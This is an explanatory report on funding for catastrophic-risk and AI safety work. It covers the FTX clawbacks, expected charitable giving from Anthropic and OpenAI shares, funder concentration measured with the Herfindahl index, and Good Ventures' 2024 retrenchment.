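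The estate did sue the Center for Applied Rationality and Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists the case as a fraudulent-transfer claim filed on 13 May 2024. The estate wanted $4.9 million that FTX had sent between March and October 2022, according to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*. The estate also complained about an unreturned $1 million deposit for a hotel Lightcone was buying, and said the centre had ignored its messages for months.

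Habryka replied that Lightcone had spent or committed the money before anyone knew of the fraud, and had run out of cash by early 2023. The hotel sale closed a week before FTX went bankrupt, so the company holding the deposit tried to return it just as everyone it knew at FTX was leaving. He admitted ignoring some messages while he looked for a lawyer. Nearly every lawyer he interviewed had advised him to do so, but he later thought that advice was a mistake. He says the estate made no counter-offer when it rejected a settlement offer worth a large part of Lightcone's assets.

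The two-year deadline for new claims in the American court passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that grantees were then probably safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had agreed to extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand worried that the six-year limit there might still apply. Another, whose grant was too small to be worth pursuing, gave all of it to charity after the deadline passed.

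The charities' repayments made little difference to FTX's customers. The final plan was to distribute up to $16.3 billion, according to CoinDesk (2024), and the charities' $70 million was about 0.4% of that. Blockworks' *FTX, Alameda to pay $12.7B in CFTC settlement per court* reports that the proposed plan would pay creditors more than 100% of their claims, but at November 2022 prices. A customer who had stored a bitcoin at FTX would therefore still take a loss, because they would get its dollar value from a time when prices were low and miss the later rise.

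### What other funders could replace

Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost Future Fund money to apply for help, but it paused most new commitments to long-term causes while it worked out how far to raise its standard for grants. Its legal team published guides to clawbacks and helped grantees find lawyers. Habryka says he asked Open Philanthropy for money to cover repayments to FTX's creditors and it declined.

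The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $24 million more in 2023 than in 2022. Even if the whole increase was a response to the collapse, it would have replaced less than a quarter of the Future Fund's minimum target for one year.

Meanwhile, the number of grantees had grown. Some people had left well-paid jobs to start organisations and were now competing with established institutes for less money. One person in the field guessed that hundreds had made career changes they would regret without FTX's support, but nobody seems to have counted. Some people now cite the episode as a reason not to rely on expected gifts of AI-company shares.

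Effective Ventures was the clearest casualty of FTX's collapse. After settling with the estate, it decided to turn all its projects into independent organisations and wind down. The group had a combined budget of more than $100 million before the collapse. Most of the projects survived its closure, but they had to set up their own boards, finance teams and legal departments. Under the old structure, problems with any one project's donor had put all of them at risk.

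### Who had been warned

Several people left Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, after a bitter split in 2018. Kerry Vaughan, who had friends among them, wrote after FTX's collapse that most of the staff had been unhappy with Bankman-Fried. They complained that he took extreme risks, had poor controls over moving money and didn't keep investors' money separate from the firm's. Vaughan did not claim that the Future Fund's staff knew about the later fraud.

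Commenters on the resignation statement by Beckstead and colleagues added to this account. One former employee recalled telling at least a handful of people that Bankman-Fried belonged in jail, and had heard that others had talked to leaders of the effective altruism movement. A leader of Lightcone had warned many colleagues that Bankman-Fried had a reputation for dishonesty. Almost everyone who passed on such concerns wanted to remain anonymous because they were afraid of him. Others in the movement repeated stories about his modest car, although the Lightcone leader was confident they knew he lived in luxury in the Bahamas.

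But there is evidence that these warnings were vague by the time they reached people who asked for them. In 2021, one commenter asked leaders of the movement whether Bankman-Fried kept his agreements. He heard that the early split had been hard and that those who left felt cheated, but nothing about broken agreements or poor controls. Another former employee disputed parts of Vaughan's account and said that anyone who heard Bankman-Fried on a podcast could tell he loved risk. The person who had talked of jail conceded that listeners probably took it as an exaggeration.

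Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. Beckstead and MacAskill were both trustees there, so this finding covers two of the Future Fund's five staff. The lead investigator, a former federal prosecutor, confirmed Effective Ventures' summary of the results (Halperin 2023). But Effective Ventures published only that summary, which doesn't identify who had heard the earlier warnings about Bankman-Fried's character.

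The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, likewise found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over the FTX grants. But it found that the two trustees' jobs at the foundation made it unclear whether they were acting for the charity or for FTX at any given time. Until October 2022, a month before the collapse, the charity had no rule requiring new trustees to disclose possible conflicts.

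The staff probably couldn't have discovered the fraud from Bankman-Fried's reputation for lying. But a complaint that he mixed investors' money with his own is much more specific, and resembles what later happened at FTX. If leaders heard that complaint, they had good reason to ask for an audit, or at least to stop promoting him and treat his promises as uncertain. The public record doesn't establish who heard it. Robinson opposes a public inquiry because it would be expensive, and people with private information have legal and reputational reasons not to cooperate. The Mintz investigation and related work had already cost more than $750,000 in legal fees.

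Lightcone's leader accepted FTX's money despite his doubts, partly because doing so would leave money from better donors for other projects. The clawbacks weakened that argument, since other donors covered part of Effective Ventures' repayment.

### Safeguards since 2022

Effective Ventures (2024) says it began tightening its procedures before the regulator opened its inquiry in December 2022. It now checks the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000 and keeps a list of people whose money it won't accept. It also hired chief executives and more lawyers and finance staff, introduced regular declarations of conflicts of interest, and made it easier for staff to report wrongdoing.

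Robinson doubts that the new donor checks would have caught Bankman-Fried. They rely mainly on a database of legal investigations and reported misconduct, and Bankman-Fried had a clean record until the week FTX failed. Finding the fraud would probably have required an expert financial audit, which a charity can hardly demand from every donor. Effective Ventures' new spending rules would have helped more. Projects must now keep a reserve and can no longer count a donor's pledge as money they already have.

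## Philanthropy paid for with shares in AI companies

By late 2026, people who work on catastrophic risks expected far more money than the FTX Future Fund had promised. Most of it would come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, but few of those shares had yet funded grants.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values that pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. The founders must therefore own about $140 billion of shares, or a little over 9% of the company.

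The offer price was $83 a share. The first public trade was at $111.50, and by 24 November the price had fallen to $81.91, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). The pledge was worth about $150 billion at the first trade and about $110 billion five days later. The drop is roughly forty times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

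Each founder also sold about $280 million of stock at the offer price, so together they have nearly $2 billion in cash they could give away now. The US treasury secretary says at least one of them will soon donate to a savings programme for American children. The founders still own the rest of their shares and could change their minds. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones did.

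Anthropic itself has committed 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offer price, to a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns, so it won't have to pay out a minimum each year. It may give to charities or pay people directly, but it won't use the shares for lobbying or political gifts.

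Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell, points out in AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) that this structure lets the company control the decisions and choose how much to disclose. Anthropic has promised to report on what the fund does. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes from the company's stock-market filing that a special class of shares will let the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely. If he is right, the seven founders will have great influence over both the fund and their own fortunes.

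Anthropic's 5,300 employees are the third source. The company matches their gifts of shares with its own. It matched early hires' gifts three to one, so a $1 million gift sent $4 million to charity. According to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Anthropic says roughly half its staff take part.

Nobody has published a total for staff gifts and matching, but the company's other figures allow a rough estimate. Anthropic says about a fifth of its shares will go to public-benefit purposes, which would be $300 billion at the offer price. Subtracting the founders' $112 billion and the fund's $75 billion leaves a little over $110 billion. Because "about a fifth" is approximate and predates the debut, the true amount could easily be tens of billions higher or lower.

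Most of that money can't be donated yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, because companies going public usually impose a "lock-up" that keeps insiders from selling right away. The filing sets several dates on which more shares may become available, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). If many holders sell on those dates, the price may fall just as staff start to donate.

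### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board. Its stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025, and about $220 billion at the company's valuation in May 2026. These shares already belong to a charity, so the foundation can spend them without waiting for a founder to keep a promise to donate.

The foundation had paid out nearly $200 million by late September, less than 0.1% of $220 billion. It aims to give $1 billion within a year, but Manifund notes that this goal counts grant agreements the foundation has approved, whether or not it has paid them. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, suspects that the foundation will eventually become a private foundation and have to pay out 5% a year. Five percent of $220 billion is $11 billion, more than the Gates Foundation plans to spend in 2026.

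The foundation's AI resilience programme is the part of its work closest to catastrophic risk. It covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for the programme. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients, and safety researchers had no way to apply.

It also needs people to choose grants. It has hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on disease, and Michael Belinsky from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Belinsky had led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, which had not named a successor by November. Its hiring had therefore weakened an existing funder before the new money paid for much safety research.

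The table shows each source's progress by late November. The staff figure comes from the subtraction above, and the OpenAI figures are based on the May valuation and the September grant totals.

| Source | Value of shares | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion | Pledged; no published total for gifts |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion | Planned, subject to stockholder approval |
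| Anthropic's staff, with matching | Perhaps $110 billion | Some already given; most shares locked up until spring |
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | Owned by a charity; over $750 million in agreements approved, nearly $200 million paid |

### From $370 billion to a yearly sum

The best-known estimate of what all this might mean comes from Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. In May 2026 Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three pools of money:

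- $220 billion at the OpenAI Foundation
- $90 billion from Anthropic's founders, or 80% of an assumed 13% stake in a company then worth $900 billion
- $60 billion from Anthropic's employees, which she considered conservative

The total is $370 billion, and spending 10% of it a year would mean $37 billion in new annual giving. Ransohoff chose 10% because foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. If both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15% a year, annual giving would be $111 billion, which she rounds to $100 billion.

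Her asset figures now look low. At the offer price, the founders' pledge is worth $112 billion. The staff's $60 billion would now be worth $100 billion if it had risen with the company's value. That brings the total to about $430 billion, or more than $500 billion with the Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic hadn't announced when she wrote.

Her critics mostly dispute the 10%. In a July debate with Berger, published in the magazine Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said that even rich donors have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year. Nick Allardice, who runs the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, puts the usual rate for the very rich at about 1.2% of assets, according to Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026).

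| Share of $370 billion spent each year | Yearly giving |
|---|---|
| 1% | $3.7 billion |
| 1.5% | $5.6 billion |
| 5% (minimum for a private foundation) | $18.5 billion |
| 10% (Ransohoff) | $37 billion |

Past giving supports the critics' view. Bridgespan found that, as of 2024, the 25 most generous American donors had given away 16% of their current wealth over their lifetimes. At 10% a year, the new donors would pass that share in under two years. Michael Kavate, a journalist quoted by Geneva Global, could think of almost no major billionaires who had consistently spent 10% or more, except MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney. Big foundations often give slowly too. Arcot (2026) cites research that 17 of the 40 largest in America averaged less than 5% over five years.

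But Reich and Allardice's rates are percentages of everything rich people own, while Ransohoff's 10% applies to money set aside for charity, so it makes more sense to use a different rate for each pool. At 5%, the OpenAI Foundation would give $11 billion a year. At 20%, donor-advised funds holding the staff's $60 billion would give $12 billion. The founders would add $1.4 billion by giving 1.2% of their whole $117 billion, on Ransohoff's figures. The total is about $24 billion a year, or $14 billion if the OpenAI Foundation stays at its present goal of $1 billion.

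Even this estimate could be too high if, as Reich fears, busy young employees leave their money in donor-advised funds for years. Ransohoff's figure might instead be too low because, as Reich also noted, someone who expects AI to transform the world within ten years has little reason to save money for later. Berger agrees that these donors may spend faster than earlier ones and doesn't consider 10% a crazy assumption, but he stresses that the amount depends on the value of two volatile companies.

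Coefficient Giving expects new money and is already preparing for still larger growth in 2027 and 2028. Berger advises anyone with cash today to spend it faster, because the new money may fill the best funding gaps once it arrives.

### How much might go to catastrophic risks

The founders haven't published a plan for dividing their money among causes. If, for illustration, a tenth of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to catastrophic risks, that would be $3.7 billion a year, several times what Coefficient now gives. At Reich's rates, a tenth would be only $370 million to $560 million, so Coefficient could remain the largest funder despite the pledge.

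These donors are most likely to fund AI safety. Berger expects a historically large increase in giving to it, and several of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism. But the same donors also care about global health and animal welfare. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, recalls that when he and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, were doctoral students, they discussed which charities do the most good. They could answer that question by funding malaria nets as easily as AI safety. Berger puts the 2025 cuts to American foreign aid at roughly $40 billion a year, so even all of Ransohoff's $37 billion would not replace the lost aid.

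Anthropic's own fund may do little for existential-risk research. When Anthropic announced the fund, it gave help for workers who lose out to AI as an example of what the fund might pay for, and said its AI safety research would stay inside the company. Outside AI, the OpenAI Foundation puts the most emphasis on curing diseases, which could help in a pandemic but isn't aimed at one.

Apart from AI itself, biological threats have the clearest prospects of funding. The OpenAI Foundation has hired Dan Wattendorf to head its work on biological resilience, and protection against engineered viruses also addresses the worry that AI could help people make them. Neither company's fund lists nuclear war, asteroids or volcanoes as a priority, so nuclear groups may have to reach individual donors through advisers such as Longview.

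### Scrutiny that depends on share prices

Safety groups test AI models, investigate accidents and propose regulations, so their work can hurt the companies whose shares pay for it. Suppose a donor holds $1 billion of Anthropic stock and gives away $100 million a year. A report that lowers the share price by 10% would cost her as much as she gives in a year. She may still be glad it was published, but a safety group's director who needs her to renew a grant has a reason to soften the next report, even if she never asks for that.

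A group that depends on money from Anthropic shares might also be biased towards criticising OpenAI, whose customers could switch to Anthropic. OpenAI could then dismiss accurate findings as a rival's propaganda. The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest, because it plans to fund research on AI safety while appointing the board of a company that such research should examine.

The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* also warns that funding for scrutiny would shrink if shares in AI companies fell. Its example is the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. Redwood's funding from Coefficient came mostly from a Facebook fortune, so it depended little on OpenAI's valuation. A future investigator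 funded with shares in AI companies would be in a weaker position.

The Next Web argues that if AI shares fell, the need for scrutiny would grow just as the budget shrank. That would be true if they fell because an AI system had caused a disaster, but if AI had simply stopped improving, the danger might be growing more slowly too. Either way, institutes would struggle to pay staff they had hired when share prices were high. If AI shares fell as far as the Packard Foundation's endowment did after 1999, Ransohoff's $37 billion would shrink to about $11 billion.

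Donors can reduce this danger by selling shares early and investing the proceeds elsewhere. They can't sell during a lock-up, and a donor who expects AI companies to keep growing will be tempted to wait. Some of the field's existing money, including Jaan Tallinn's, is exposed to the same danger.

### How funders have responded

Berger's defence is that somebody has to pay for safeguards before governments are ready, and that leaving AI companies to regulate themselves would be worse. He told Semafor that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He also expects the new donors to follow the advice of organisations like his well under half the time. His first argument is sound, but it justifies philanthropy in general. Critics could accept it and still want the money to come from people without AI shares.

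Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient's main donors, invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that they moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. They haven't disclosed which non-profit, and Pollard's account of the transfer gives no value for the stake. The transfer answers the charge that they fund AI safety to get richer, but their giving may still depend on Anthropic's success, because a non-profit funding the same causes would have more to give if the shares rose.

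Coefficient's policy of October 2026 applies only to shares it gets through its own investments. By default, it donates these shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which is a sensible choice because the charity doesn't assess AI companies and has no grantees who do. These gifts are separate from the $212 million in cash from Good Ventures that Coefficient Giving (2026) announced in August for the same charity to buy mosquito nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient hasn't ruled out exceptions to the policy, and it could change a default more easily than a ban.

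Other funders refuse the money. Astralis, the British pooled fund, takes no donations from the major AI companies or their employees, or from governments and political parties active in AI policy. It had mobilised more than $60 million in 2026 by August and was aiming for about $100 million by the end of the year. $100 million would support a fair number of independent groups, but it is only about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety. Manifund doesn't mention outside investors in its description of the rule, so someone who made a fortune from Anthropic shares without ever working there might still be able to give.

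## How concentrated the funding is

Coefficient Giving alone supplied most of the money for AI safety in 2025, even though Trace, a database that Manifund launched in August 2026, lists more than 800 funders. AI-company fortunes could bring many new donors to research on catastrophic risks, but the field could still depend heavily on one funder.

The simplest measure of concentration is the largest funder's share of the total. It shows how much money would disappear if that funder left, but ignores how the rest is divided. The concentration index, which economists call the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, includes every funder by summing their squared shares, H = Σ sᵢ², where sᵢ is funder i's share. H is 1 if a single funder gives everything and close to 0 if many small funders give equal amounts. The effective number of funders, 1/H, is the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the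 same H.

Two imaginary fields with four funders each can have very different results:

| Funders' shares | H | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 | 4 |
| 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.85² + 3 × 0.05² = 0.73 | 1.4 |

Because the formula squares each funder's share, small funders barely affect the result. If a hundred donors shared the last 15% in the second field, the effective number would rise only from 1.37 to 1.38.

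### AI safety in 2025 and 2026

Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026 estimates what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. One of them, Macroscopic, is a Swiss non-profit that works on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. A dash means the bulletin has no figure.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
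| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | — | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
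| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11 million |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (Jan Beckers) | — | $10 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1,852 million** |
| **Coefficient's share** | **72%** | **54%** |
| **H** | **0.54** | **0.33** |
| **Effective number of funders** | **1.8** | **3.0** |

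In 2025, funding was slightly more concentrated than it would have been if two funders had each paid half. Coefficient, the largest funder, should more than double its giving in 2026, but concentration should still fall because the combined giving of all other funders is expected to grow more than fivefold, from $157 million to $852 million.

Even on the 2026 estimates, the second-largest funder, the OpenAI Foundation, gives only a quarter as much as Coefficient. An effective number of three funders therefore doesn't give an institute three comparable places to apply.

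The index can also improve when the field loses its largest funder. If Coefficient had given nothing in 2025 and the others had given the same amounts, the effective number of funders would have been 4.1 instead of 1.8, but the field would have had 28% of the money it received.

### How far to trust the estimates

Coefficient's $409 million includes some money that wasn't for AI, because it counts all $85 million from the fund for cross-cutting work, which also pays for projects on biotechnology and effective altruism. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million to AI safety that year. Using that figure, its share was 69% and the effective number of funders was 2.0. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total also includes a smaller amount for other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* attributes about 86% of its grants to AI. Macroscopic's $100 million for 2026 is the most it plans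 to give across all its causes, including animal welfare.

Double counting matters less, and removing it would hardly change the index, because the overlaps involve some of the smallest funders. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, so that money may be in both rows. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, which may also be counted twice.

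Funders missing from Manifund's table could matter more. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy in 2023, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, of which Coefficient's $168 million would have been 22% to 37%. Manifund must be using a narrower definition, because if the other funders in its table had given as much in 2024 as they did in 2025, the 2024 total would have been only about $325 million.

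Coefficient gave only a ratio, so it is hard to tell whose money makes up the difference. The same article described funding from Coefficient and Good Ventures as a "concentrated share" of the field's total. They are clearly the largest source, but the 72% figure covers only the funders Manifund chose to include.

The 2026 figures are forecasts, and some have already changed a lot. Manifund earlier forecast $350 million for Longview by doubling the amount Longview seemed to have moved in the first half of the year. Its current forecast of $200 million comes from recruitment material that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's guess, based on more than $130 million in grants that the foundation was finalising in June.

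If Coefficient reaches $1 billion but every other funder gives half the expected amount, Coefficient's share will be 70% and the effective number of funders will be 2.0. Most of the apparent improvement since 2025 therefore depends on money that hadn't been publicly accounted for by November.

### Counting donors instead of funds

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Jaan Tallinn was the only donor to its main round in 2025, so it made little difference whether one counted the fund or its donor. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz's money appears in three rows of the table. He and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient's budget, and he also gave $29.03 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Tallinn gave $34.10 million to the same main round and offered $10 million to the Lightcone Commons round.

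If all of Coefficient's money is counted as coming from Moskovitz and Tuna, grouping the money by donor raises the top share to 56% and lowers the effective number from 3.0 to 2.9. The change is small because $34 million adds little to $1 billion. The overlap matters more to an applicant who sees the Survival and Flourishing Fund as an alternative to Coefficient, because 46% of the fund's main round came from Coefficient's main donor.

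Coefficient's other donors could change the result much more. Coefficient Giving says they supplied about a fifth of the money it directed to all causes in 2025. If many separate donors also supplied a fifth of its AI money in 2026, Moskovitz and Tuna's share would be 45% and the effective number would be 4.2. The effective number is probably closer to 2.9, because most of the outside money Coefficient had directed before 2026 went to global health. Even so, a split of Coefficient's AI grants by donor would improve the estimate more than any other missing figure.

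| Assumption | Largest share | H | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, by fund | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 2025, using Coefficient's own AI total | 69% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 2026, by fund | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 2026, if everyone except Coefficient gives half the forecast | 70% | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| 2026, by donor | 56% | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| 2026, by donor, if others supply a fifth of Coefficient's money | 45% | 0.24 | 4.2 |

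The donor calculation still counts each of Longview, Astralis and the Tactical Opportunities Fund as one donor, although each handles money from several people. Splitting them up would raise the effective number of donors only to about 3.0. A donor with 56% of the money contributes 0.56², or 0.31, to H, so the effective number can't be more than about 3.2, even if thousands of people share the rest.

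### Nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters

Private funding for nuclear security was much less concentrated than AI safety funding is now. Before MacArthur left the field, it supplied about 32% of the money by Toma's figures, or 45% by its own estimate. Based on GiveWell's list of the five largest funders in 2012, H was 0.23 and the effective number of funders was 4.4. These five gave $27 million of the roughly $30 million that GiveWell estimated came from the major American foundations, so including smaller funders might raise the effective number to about 5.5.

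The money has not become more evenly spread since MacArthur left. The nuclear grants that Carnegie announced in October 2025 and January 2026 come to $11.4 million, or 38% of the roughly $30 million that private donors are thought to give each year. That share is rough, because some grants may cover more than one year and the annual total is uncertain.

How concentrated biosecurity funding is depends on which diseases count. Coefficient committed $65 million in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $2.5 million. Counting only these two as funders of work on the worst pandemics, Coefficient has a 96% share and the effective number of funders is 1.1. There are other funders, though. Founders Pledge reports that its catastrophic-risk programme, which covers several kinds of threat, received $10.8 million in 2025. Even if all of that had gone to biosecurity, Coefficient's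 share of the three funders' total would be 83%.

Gates and Wellcome each promised the vaccine coalition CEPI $150 million over five years, or $30 million a year. Adding their money to Coefficient's and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lowers Coefficient's share to 51% and raises the effective number of funders to 2.7. But CEPI mostly prepares for epidemics that could not end civilisation, so these figures combine existential-risk funding with funding for general epidemic preparedness.

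There are too few records to calculate a useful concentration index for asteroids, supervolcanoes or feeding people after a global disaster. Open Philanthropy's two grants for nuclear-winter research averaged about $1 million a year, and one grant can provide most of the funding in a subject that small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters $30,000 in 2025. The asteroid charity B612 raised only $1 million to $2 million a year when it was trying to build a telescope. Most of that came from individuals, so its funding may have been less concentrated than its small budget would imply.

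The next table compares the totals. The biosecurity figures include only the funders in the calculations above, without Founders Pledge, so they are minimums.

| Threat | Private funding per year | Largest funder's share |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change, 2023 | $9–15 billion | No comparable figure |
| AI safety, 2025 | $566 million | 72% |
| Biosecurity, 2025 | $68 million, or $128 million with CEPI | 96%, or 51% with CEPI |
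| Nuclear security before MacArthur left | $47 million | 32% |
| Nuclear security after MacArthur left | About $30 million | Perhaps 38% |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and food after a disaster | Single-digit millions or less for each, by a 2014 estimate | Too few records |

Climate donors gave 16 to 27 times as much in 2023 as Manifund's AI safety funders did in 2025. If the 2026 forecasts are right, that ratio will fall to between 5 and 8, unless climate giving has also grown. AI safety received about 19 times as much private money in 2025 as nuclear security does now.

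Governments pay for much of the work on some threats and little on others, so these figures don't measure how well protected people are. NASA's planned asteroid telescope alone is expected to cost about $1.2 billion, more than twice the total for AI safety in 2025. Charities therefore have a smaller gap to fill in asteroid research than the table suggests.

### What the index misses

H doesn't account for the chance that funders fail together. Suppose two funders each supply half a field's money, which makes H 0.5, and each has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that both fail is 1% if their fortunes are unrelated, but 10% if both own shares in the same company and would fail if and only if the company did.

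AI safety is moving towards the second case. Pollard reported that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity. If each gave the same amount, the index would count seven funders, but a fall in Anthropic's share price would hit all seven at once. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) points out that the money comes from the same few companies whether founders, employees or corporate budgets provide it.

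Some older donors may be exposed too. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are "pretty leveraged into AI". He asked several knowledgeable people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that safety funding would matter much less in that case, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly.

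If Moskovitz and Tuna, Tallinn and the OpenAI Foundation were counted as one donor, they would supply 72% of the 2026 money, and the effective number would fall from 2.9 to 1.9. Grouping Moskovitz and Tuna with the others is too pessimistic, because their fortune comes mainly from Facebook. Smith reports that this fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given away. But Facebook's parent company, Meta, is also investing heavily in AI, so its shares could fall in the same crash.

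Funders with separate money can also rely on the same people for advice. Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares evaluated grants for Tallinn in 2025 and are now evaluators for Lightcone Commons, which Moskovitz also funds. Lowe Lundin, head of the Transformative AI Fund, is another. JueYan Zhang, founder of the Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on an AI safety advisory board at Schmidt Sciences with Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Coefficient. Coefficient also refers donors to Longview and to Zhang's fund, although it values both partly for their independence.

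Conversely, one donor can rely on many people's judgement. Tallinn relied on twelve evaluators in 2025, and an institute could get some of his money with strong support from only one of them. Measuring how concentrated these decisions are would require knowing who argued for each grant and who could have blocked it, but most funders don't publish that information.

The index also describes the whole field, not individual institutes. Coefficient's $25.6 million grant to BlueDot was 36% of the $71 million BlueDot has raised, far below Coefficient's share of all AI safety funding. If the best-known institutes keep any single funder's share below half, as many of them want to, lesser-known ones may depend on Coefficient even more than the field-wide average.

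Shared beliefs among funders are the hardest to measure. Ten funders giving equal amounts would have an effective number of ten, even if they would all reject the same proposal. Within AI safety, funders' priorities differ. Tallinn wants liability laws, off-switches and other restrictions on AI, while Astralis concentrates on Europe and Asia, and its grantees include a safety hub in Singapore. But most of these funders agree that AI is the most urgent catastrophic risk, so having more of them does little for researchers who study other risks, such as volcanic eruptions.

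## What depending on a few funders has meant

Depending on one donor causes little visible trouble while the donor keeps paying and agrees with the researchers. In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, stopped funding several kinds of work at once. Unlike FTX, it hadn't run out of money, and unlike MacArthur, which had left nuclear security, it wasn't leaving a whole field. The people who lost grants still had to find new funders, and there were few to ask.

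### Good Ventures narrows its giving

Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of areas and, by default, would not enter new ones. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. But Good Ventures supplied roughly $800 million in 2025, and 5% of that is $40 million, about what the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave in all of 2024.

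Good Ventures didn't publish a list of the areas. Alexander Berger passed on the news in a forum post, *An update from Good Ventures*, and a commenter listed the ones they knew about: wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, gene editing, and "digital minds" (whether AI systems could deserve moral concern). Most of these have little to do with human extinction. But Oliver Habryka said that Open Philanthropy could no longer fund his Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum, and Good Ventures also would not support some conservative groups working on AI policy.

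The official reason was that the foundation's leaders had stretched themselves too thin. Dustin Moskovitz added in the comments that money had felt almost infinite while Good Ventures was expanding, and he had assumed that his energy, attention and political influence were too. He felt answerable for whatever he funded, and he had disagreed with the results too often to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement by default. Habryka objected that the new policy worked as a blacklist, because it excluded people for their methods or associations even if they worked on AI safety, Moskovitz's own priority. Moskovitz replied that he couldn't know every grantee and so had to cut broadly. He wrote of the community around LessWrong, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", even if funding it seemed likely to do more good than harm.

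A grantee could therefore have lost the money despite doing excellent work. Open Philanthropy's staff hadn't made the decision. Berger apologised to the grantees for the surprise and called heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially for work on catastrophic risks.

Moskovitz also thought that his dominance was keeping other donors away. Habryka disagreed, believing that the odd subjects Good Ventures was dropping had attracted Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. Tallinn became a patron after reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, which supports Habryka's view, but nobody knows how many donors the same subjects put off.

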